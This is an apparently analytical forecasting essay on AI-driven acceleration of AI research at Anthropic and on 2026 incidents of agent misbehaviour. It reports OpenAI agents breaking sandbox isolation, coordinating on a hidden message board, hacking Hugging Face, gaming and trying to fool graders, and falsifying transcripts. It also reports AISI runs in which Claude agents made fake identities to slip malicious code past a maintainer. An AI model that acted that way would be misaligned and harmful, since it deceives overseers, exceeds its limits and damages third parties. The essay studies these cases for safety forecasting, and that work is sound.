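Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see the benchmark result and the 80% figure, but not most of the reasoning that connects them.

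Even full publication might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. The worry about helping competitors is reasonable, but it means the public is less likely to see more useful evidence.

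Outsiders have other reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Because one METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined, a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, and METR disclosed all of it.

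### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that speedup at about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

She starts by treating a model's capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithmic improvement that gets the same result from half the compute counts as a doubling. Because the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Call the growth rate of training compute c and that of algorithmic efficiency m. If overall progress becomes s times as fast while compute grows as before, then algorithmic progress has to become

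1 + (s − 1)(1 + c/m)

times as fast. For a doubling, s is 2. If compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, algorithmic progress must triple. If compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency, it must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra widens her range to between two and three, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. METR's own figures support this. An AI contribution that raises the overall pace to 1.72 times its old level requires algorithmic progress to be between 2.1 and 2.4 times as fast.

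Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking and typing alone won't speed up algorithmic progress by the same amount. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With compute on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

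That is enough to reach the faster pace but not to maintain it. The easiest improvements go first, so researchers who work faster run out of them sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but Cotra assumes that this growth hasn't sped up to match, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Suppose a developer normally needs 50% more labour each year to offset the growing difficulty. After a year of finding improvements two to three times as fast, its researchers have used up an extra one to two years' worth, which multiplies the labour they need by a further 1.5 to 2.25. The range of four to nine becomes six to 20. The 50% is only an illustration, but it shows how Cotra can get from four to nine to "maybe" ten.

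A tenfold speed-up in this sense is greater than the gain from having ten times as many researchers, because they would spend much of their time coordinating. Cotra compares the speed-up to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The first assumption is that progress on Anthropic's index tracks effective compute. If developers have found ways to train for the kind of task in the index, scores can rise twice as fast without a matching increase in general efficiency. The labour speed-up would then be much smaller. METR lists the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers as one reason its estimate might be too high.

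The equal weights for labour and compute matter even more. If labour has a weight of w instead of one half, it has to increase by a factor of the required speed-up raised to the power 1/w.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

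Nobody outside the developers knows the right weight, and it may change. A shortage of computing power would make extra labour less useful, but researchers could get more from the same compute if they learned to test ideas in smaller experiments. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute. If some experiments have to run at full size, extra labour won't produce their results sooner.

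Cotra also applies her model to an acceleration that she largely attributes to AI. If hiring explains more of that acceleration than METR believes, a smaller contribution from AI would be enough to account for the rest. Her general point, that labour has to speed up more than progress because it is only one of several inputs, holds under a wide range of assumptions. Her figure of ten is much less secure, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

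### Why a twelvefold gain in a poll is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra says the figure is surprisingly close to her own estimate.

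The polls were informal, with staff voting by emoji reaction on Slack. METR gave them very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity differs from the speed of the whole company. An engineer may be right that AI cut the time to write a program from 12 hours to one, but still have to wait two days for a training run. People also tend to use AI most on tasks where it helps most, and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing without it.

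More careful surveys have similar trouble. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, wording and framing, and cited its own previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

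Records of output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since line counts ignore quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that if each line was as good as before, an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagreed.

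Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such numbers more clearly. A fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely for Mythos. Anthropic's later internal models are better, but Cotra's estimate would still require a big increase within a few months.

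Cotra's formula can be inverted to calculate how much progress each labour estimate would produce. The last column gives a range because compute could have been growing half as fast as algorithmic efficiency or equally fast. The calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so the true values would be somewhat lower.

| Labour speed-up | Where the number comes from | Overall pace of progress |
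|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Kwa's lower limit | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 3 times | Median gain in speed in METR's survey | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| 4 times | The claim that Redwood Research doubts for Mythos | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 10 times | Cotra's estimate | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic's staff polls | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

A two- to fourfold gain would be large, but it would fall well short of doubling overall progress.

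### Evidence for a smaller acceleration

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, as it seemed to be with Mythos.

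Public models' scores show little sign that the rate of progress has doubled, either. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If progress had continued at 14 points a year until October 2025 and then doubled, the top score would have reached about 178. Even 1.4 times the old rate would have given about 170. Public models lag behind internal ones, so a recent acceleration might not have appeared yet. But these scores are hard to reconcile with an industry-wide doubling since October 2025.

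OpenAI's study in November 2026 found only a small increase on a similar metric. OpenAI also uses its models heavily for research, so the difference from Anthropic needs an explanation. The two companies may use AI differently or measure progress differently, or Anthropic may have been recovering from a slower period. In that last case, Anthropic's figure would be a poor guide to what other developers will do next.

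Anthropic's own estimates were lower until recently. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi.

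In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Deciding which research question to pursue is not that kind of task, and the benchmarks leave it out. If a model gets twice as good at running experiments but no better at choosing them, the benchmark trend will overstate its value to researchers.

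METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and AI was taking over more research tasks. A forecaster who lowers the estimate because of saturation and gradable tasks should also consider these reasons.

For Anthropic's next models, a range of 1.3 to 3 is a sensible starting point, since METR is independent of Anthropic and saw internal data that almost no other outsider has seen. For the industry's public frontier, 1 to 1.4 fits the record better. Researchers preparing for both Anthropic's internal models and OpenAI's next release may therefore need two forecasts.

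### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra summarises the July 2026 version as two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

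The threshold matters because Anthropic tied safeguards to it. According to Rodriguez, the company plans that by the time it reaches the threshold, it will have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development.

The policy's wording left room for dispute. METR compared current progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier pace. If that pace were 20% faster than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.6-fold. However, the word "expect" makes the threshold easier to cross, because Anthropic can cross it before its measurements show a doubling.

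Anthropic's August report concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. Brinsa compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "not yet by a factor of 2" misled readers about how close the threshold was.

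METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra wrote that, on her reading of METR's main assessment, they had crossed it.

Anthropic conceded much of the point four days later. Before its stock market listing, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model itself does not meet the threshold,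 though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

It is still disputed when Anthropic crossed the threshold. If it was in July, as METR suspects, the public learned of it about four months late. A safety researcher who waited for the announcement would have lost most of a six-month planning period.

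### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

A better model speeds up the research that produces the next model, which then speeds up research further. If each round is quicker than the one before, progress keeps accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this compounding implies superintelligence within a year. METR had tentatively found no major bottlenecks at Anthropic, and it saw a substantial risk that further gains would accelerate progress again.

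The loop speeds up only if better models add research ability faster than new ideas become harder to find. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes 80% as long as the last, the next rounds take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and even infinitely many rounds would take only 30 months in total. If each round instead takes 110% as long as the last because the easy ideas have gone, the loop slows down. A forecaster can't tell which case applies after only one or two rounds, particularly when company decisions also affect how long each round takes.

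Claims about research that needs no people are much stronger. METR notes that in some economic models, full automation leads within months to many years of progress at the current rate. Cotra's formula gives a rough sense of scale. If full automation were equivalent to speeding up labour a hundredfold, and compute grew as before, algorithmic progress would be ten times as fast and overall progress 5.5 to seven times as fast. Six months of such research would produce roughly three years of progress at the pace before automation.

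That result depends on several assumptions that may not hold. If labour has a weight of only 0.3 because experiments depend heavily on compute, six months bring 15 to 18 months of progress. If the weight stays at one half but difficulty rises by the illustrative 50% for each year's worth of ideas, they bring two to two and a half years. These calculations hold the AI researchers' ability fixed, but people who expect explosive growth do so because they think that ability would improve during the six months. Better models would then add labour while the remaining ideas got harder, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

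Research also has to be fully automated first, and in October people still directed Anthropic's research. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads research there by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Even on that fast schedule, a six-month forecast made in December 2026 ends in June 2027, before full automation.

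Anthropic has announced one measure aimed directly at the loop. On 30 November, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January. The article objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capabilities work. The 14-day wait would have a small effect in any case, because researchers can keep using the previous model and would lose only two weeks of the new model's advantage over it.

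Over six months, compounding changes the forecast less than long-run scenarios suggest. If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, the company will make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in 11.4. If the pace doubles again smoothly by the end of the period, that figure rises to about 16 months, and if it falls steadily back to the old rate, the figure is about nine. Uncertainty about today's pace has a larger effect, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives eight to 18 months even if the pace doesn't change further. Someone planning six months ahead would learn more from a better measurement of the current rate, including unreleased models, than from settling the argument about an intelligence explosion.

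## How a different objective changes what a model does

Researchers could know exactly how capable the next models will be and still not know how they will behave. After a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked computers outside its task during hacking tests. OpenAI normally gives research models a sparse harness and system prompt. When it gave the same model the harness and system prompt that customers get, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but even a much smaller effect would matter to a forecaster.

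Five conditions contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. A forecaster can ask about each before the next model arrives: whether training rewarded persistence, whether some tasks are impossible, whether the model has a score worth gaming, which safeguards are off, and whether the model can reach other agents or the internet.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. When they write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, their evidence is usually what the agent wrote in its chain of thought. They had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved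 in the attack. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the attackers' point of view. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so any explanation of that depends on OpenAI's own account.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in popular software (*ExploitGym*, 2026). In each task, the agent receives a known flaw and must write an exploit that lets it run commands the software should not allow. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target program. In OpenAI's runs, the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail.

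Some of the tasks have no solution, because a real flaw can still be useless to an attacker. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The benchmark creators' estimate that 30 to 40% are unsolvable therefore looks too high, unless models got some of their correct answers by cheating.

Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board they later set up. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An agent that cannot succeed in the permitted way has more reason to look for another way. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Agents on impossible tasks may have run for longer, so the effects of difficulty and run length are hard to separate.

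To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer and switched off the classifiers that automatically block dangerous cyber requests. Both choices are reasonable in a capability test, but they also gave the agents more time to look for forbidden routes and removed a barrier that would probably have stopped many of the actions that followed.

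### What training had rewarded

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the internal model was comparable in scale to Sol and that it had trained the model to be persistent and work with other agents. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had removed the model's refusals or built it to misbehave for research.

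This comparison is suggestive but not a clean experiment. The 95% share depends partly on how many runs OpenAI gave each model. The two models may also differ in ability despite their similar scale, since early accounts described the internal model as more capable.

When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that its models had earned rewards for getting round restrictions. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using only the outputs a hidden copy gave for the inputs it sent. The agent found a way into the place where OpenAI stored the library, copied the library and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time.

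This was reward hacking, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model. A task that OpenAI had set up badly could reinforce the same behavior as a badly designed score, because the agent got the reward only if it broke out.

Training also seems to have taught the agents to look for one another. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to channels nobody had provided. In May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared system asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. Over one training run, the rate of serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose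 sharply. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so a developer tracking only that rate would have missed the change.

### How isolated agents came to communicate

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but all the agents could install software from the same internal package store. After agents compromised the store in June and caused an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents.

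Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the package store and found that it could leave short messages there, so it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so no more than about 6% of the agents took part. Even a very rare behaviour can matter at this scale. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, and that the agents act independently. A tester who runs 100 agents has only a 1% chance of seeing one do it. With 20,000 agents, the chance is

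1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Once a board exists, other agents only have to find it. The true rate was probably higher than in this example, because agents in the same tests had set up a different board about five hours earlier.

The board soon became organised. About ten hours after it began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this agent. The agents developed mailboxes, a way to send large files in pieces, and rules for vetoing risky actions. They did not always coordinate well, and once an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered.

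### Why about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included.

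The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions, and interfere with the grading process. This was difficult because they lacked information about how the grading worked. Some agents treated datasets on Hugging Face as a possible source of records from earlier runs, which could reveal more about the grading.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown software flaws to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and later to run their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and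 OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week later.

About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The investigators had an AI agent classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many of these agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
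| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But a focus on the scorer rather than answer keys fits the agents' circumstances, since they could already calculate the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

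OpenAI describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference affects which precautions would have helped. Securing the answer keys would have done little to stop an agent that already had its flag. If the agents had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, they would probably still have cheated, but they would have had much less reason to attack another company.

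Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what they did. An agent that had gained access to someone's email credentials asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

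Some agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs so that the others could learn how the grading worked. The volunteers were usually agents with little budget left, and other agents sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. OpenAI's collaboration training may explain this, since an agent trained to carry out colleagues' requests may treat a stranger's message as an instruction. The investigators did not test that explanation.

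### What the agents tried to conceal

Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, they looked for ways to falsify them. They eventually made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers might have missed better disguised cases. They saw no sign that an agent had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July.

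OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two reports describe different logs or different runs.

The agents often wrote about getting past automatic checks and very rarely about deceiving people. This is only somewhat reassuring for a safety team, because a transcript that an agent altered to get past a grader may also mislead a person who relies on it to investigate an incident.

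The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, a developer that penalised suspicious reasoning during training might produce a model that misbehaves just as much but leaves less evidence. Two models with the same capability scores could then differ in how easy their misbehaviour is to detect.

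### Whether the agents had goals of their own

In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus is somewhat reassured that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take control of the world. He argues that they were following instructions and formed no high-level goal of their own. He also points out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, so the incident was closer to an upper bound on the danger than to an ordinary failure. He still expects more such incidents.

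Marcus wrote in July, before the investigators published their findings. Those findings mostly support his view of the attack's purpose, since it grew out of the agents' efforts to pass the test. They fit less well with the claim that the agents were following instructions. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw, but they pursued a passing score in ways this rule prohibited, and discussed the rule at length while trying to get around it.

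The agents also sacrificed their own runs, which agents that cared only about their own scores would not have done. This may have been a side effect of collaboration training, and it does not show that the agents had a long-term plan. But agents that help one another cheat can cause a lot of damage without such a plan. Forecasters should therefore look for places where the score and the instructions conflict, even if they doubt that the next model will have ambitions of its own.

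### What was foreseeable

The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should have surprised nobody. Five sets of cyber tests, including ExploitGym itself, had shown that frontier models could find and exploit flaws in real software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate networks, and Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software during Irregular's tests. Many of these results involved chaining several exploits, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

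Epoch AI made this argument after the incident, but the evidence it cites was available beforehand. Epoch AI also accepts that the exact details of the incident would have been hard to predict.

Some of the behaviour was foreseeable too. Sol had cheated unusually often in METR's June tests. AISI had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible cyber challenge and tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure. A forecaster could have predicted that a persistent model with an impossible task and no cyber safeguards might attack its test environment, but would have had much less reason to predict that hundreds of agents would work together to deceive an imaginary grader.

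Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had already read OpenAI's first public account when she began, and she was still wrong about five things:

1. She expected a few escaped agents, or one agent with several subagents, and found about 1,200 separate agents in contact.
2. She thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled or describe chance encounters with one another's files, and found several working communication channels.
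3. She assumed that the agents wanted answer keys, but most of them wanted to learn how to fool the scorer.
4. She had not expected agents to risk their own tasks for the group.
5. She had not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up their misbehaviour, and these agents worked hard to falsify their transcripts.

The number of agents involved, the messaging and the sacrifices appear only when many agents can reach one another, so testing one agent at a time could not have revealed them. The attempts to falsify records depended on what the agents had read about the grading, so a small change in the available documents might have removed them. The surprises mostly involved interactions between the models and their surroundings, which capability benchmarks are not designed to measure. These surprises also contributed to Cotra's warning about the following six months.

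### Similar behaviour in Anthropic's and AISI's tests

Anthropic's models did similar things, so OpenAI's training cannot be the whole explanation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one experimental version. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

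AISI found another case in its own tests two days before Anthropic's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
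|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, although both could consistently take over AISI's earlier simulated networks. The gap may reflect differences in training, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

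In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

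Errors in some of AISI's prompts had led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Agents also broke out of the task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the errors can't explain every case. The limits on what agents were allowed to do were less clear than in OpenAI's tests. According to Out-Law, AISI acknowledged that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet.

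| Condition | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | AISI's 122 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for persistence | OpenAI trained for it and also rewarded some forbidden shortcuts | Agents were persistent, but AISI did not report on their training |
| Impossible tasks | No model had solved 198 of 898 | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| A score worth gaming | Agents tried for days to fool a supposed grader | Agents were mainly trying to solve the challenge |
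| Safeguards switched off | No cyber classifiers, and only light standing instructions | No cyber classifiers, and no explicit ban on contacting people |
| Other agents and the internet | Agents broke through the intended isolation | AISI allowed internet access, and agents left one another public messages |

The two incidents also differed in how the agents treated people. An OpenAI agent vetoed an email to a stranger because it considered it social engineering, while a Mythos 5 agent made up people to deceive a real person. One veto is too little evidence of a general difference between the models, but it shows why testers can't assume that a model willing to break one rule will break every other rule, or that a limit observed in one model will hold in the next.

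### Forecasting the conditions as well as the model

A useful forecast of behaviour covers the next model's likely training and test conditions as well as its capability. Predicting only that the next model will be better at hacking leaves out most of what mattered in July. A better forecast might be that if the next model is at least as good at hacking as Sol, if its developer has rewarded persistence, and if thousands of copies share a service while working on tasks that include impossible ones, some of them will probably try to get outside the test. The forecaster can then change one condition at a time. She should expect fewer attempts if all the tasks are solvable, and she should expect attempts to spread less easily if the copies don't share a service.

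Outsiders rarely know all the conditions in advance. OpenAI, for example, described the rewarded shortcuts only after the attack. Forecasters who lack such information should consider several plausible kinds of training, including ones that reward persistence and cooperation. Developers have good reasons to keep rewarding both qualities because they are commercially valuable. Large groups of agents are also becoming common. Claude Fable 5.2's team of more than 1,000 subagents was close in size to the group on OpenAI's message board, although Anthropic set up that collaboration on purpose.

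None of these results measures how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts that OpenAI had selected for their connection with the message board or the attack, so the proportion of those agents that misbehaved is weak evidence about agents in general. AISI's 10 runs in 122, about 8%, came from tests in which it had removed safeguards, allowed open internet access and set a difficult hacking challenge. That figure is not the risk that a model will invent fake identities when a customer asks it to repair a spreadsheet. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing and could not tell how likely the behaviour would be in other settings. It was also unsure when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world.

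Researchers also can't use OpenAI's hundredfold reduction to work out how often agents would attack outside systems in customer use. If 5% of agents did so under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or 500 in a million runs. But a million customer sessions would contain few impossible hacking tasks, so the real number could be far lower. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how often customers create the dangerous conditions and how often the model misbehaves when they do. The July incidents provide some evidence about how often the model misbehaves under those conditions, but almost none about how often customers create them.

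## What slightly more capable models might do

Stronger models could misbehave more because they can do more, or misbehave less because developers get better at training them. The evidence from 2026 supports both possibilities, sometimes for the same pair of models.

### Misbehaviour across model generations

In July 2026, AISI measured how often five models cheated on its hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, such as attacking the machine the model is running on. Another language model read the runs and flagged attempts to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs for each model:

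| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, had the lowest cheating rate. Chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, since it is about three standard errors if the runs are independent. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

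These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. A stronger model might also cheat in ways that are harder to spot, which would make it look more honest than it is. Asking the models didn't solve this problem, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Many never mentioned cheating in their chain of thought, while others considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

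In September, AISI reported much more serious behaviour by two of the three OpenAI models it had given a security test in a simulated environment. They carried out complete supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that other people would install, even though that software was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.5 never did this, GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did it in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers.

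GPT-5.5 and Sol cheated about equally often in July, so researchers could not have predicted from those rates that only Sol would carry out these attacks.

OpenAI's test of a similar behaviour gave the opposite result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

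Both results could be accurate. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of violation that happened in July without learning to avoid a different kind. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the incident's outside investigators, takes this view, and Transformer quotes him describing the improvement as "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives". Less pessimistically, the training may have improved the model's general behaviour, but not enough to stop a persistent model with more skill from completing an attack that Sol would have abandoned or failed at. A completion rate can't show which explanation is right, because it depends on both capability and propensity.

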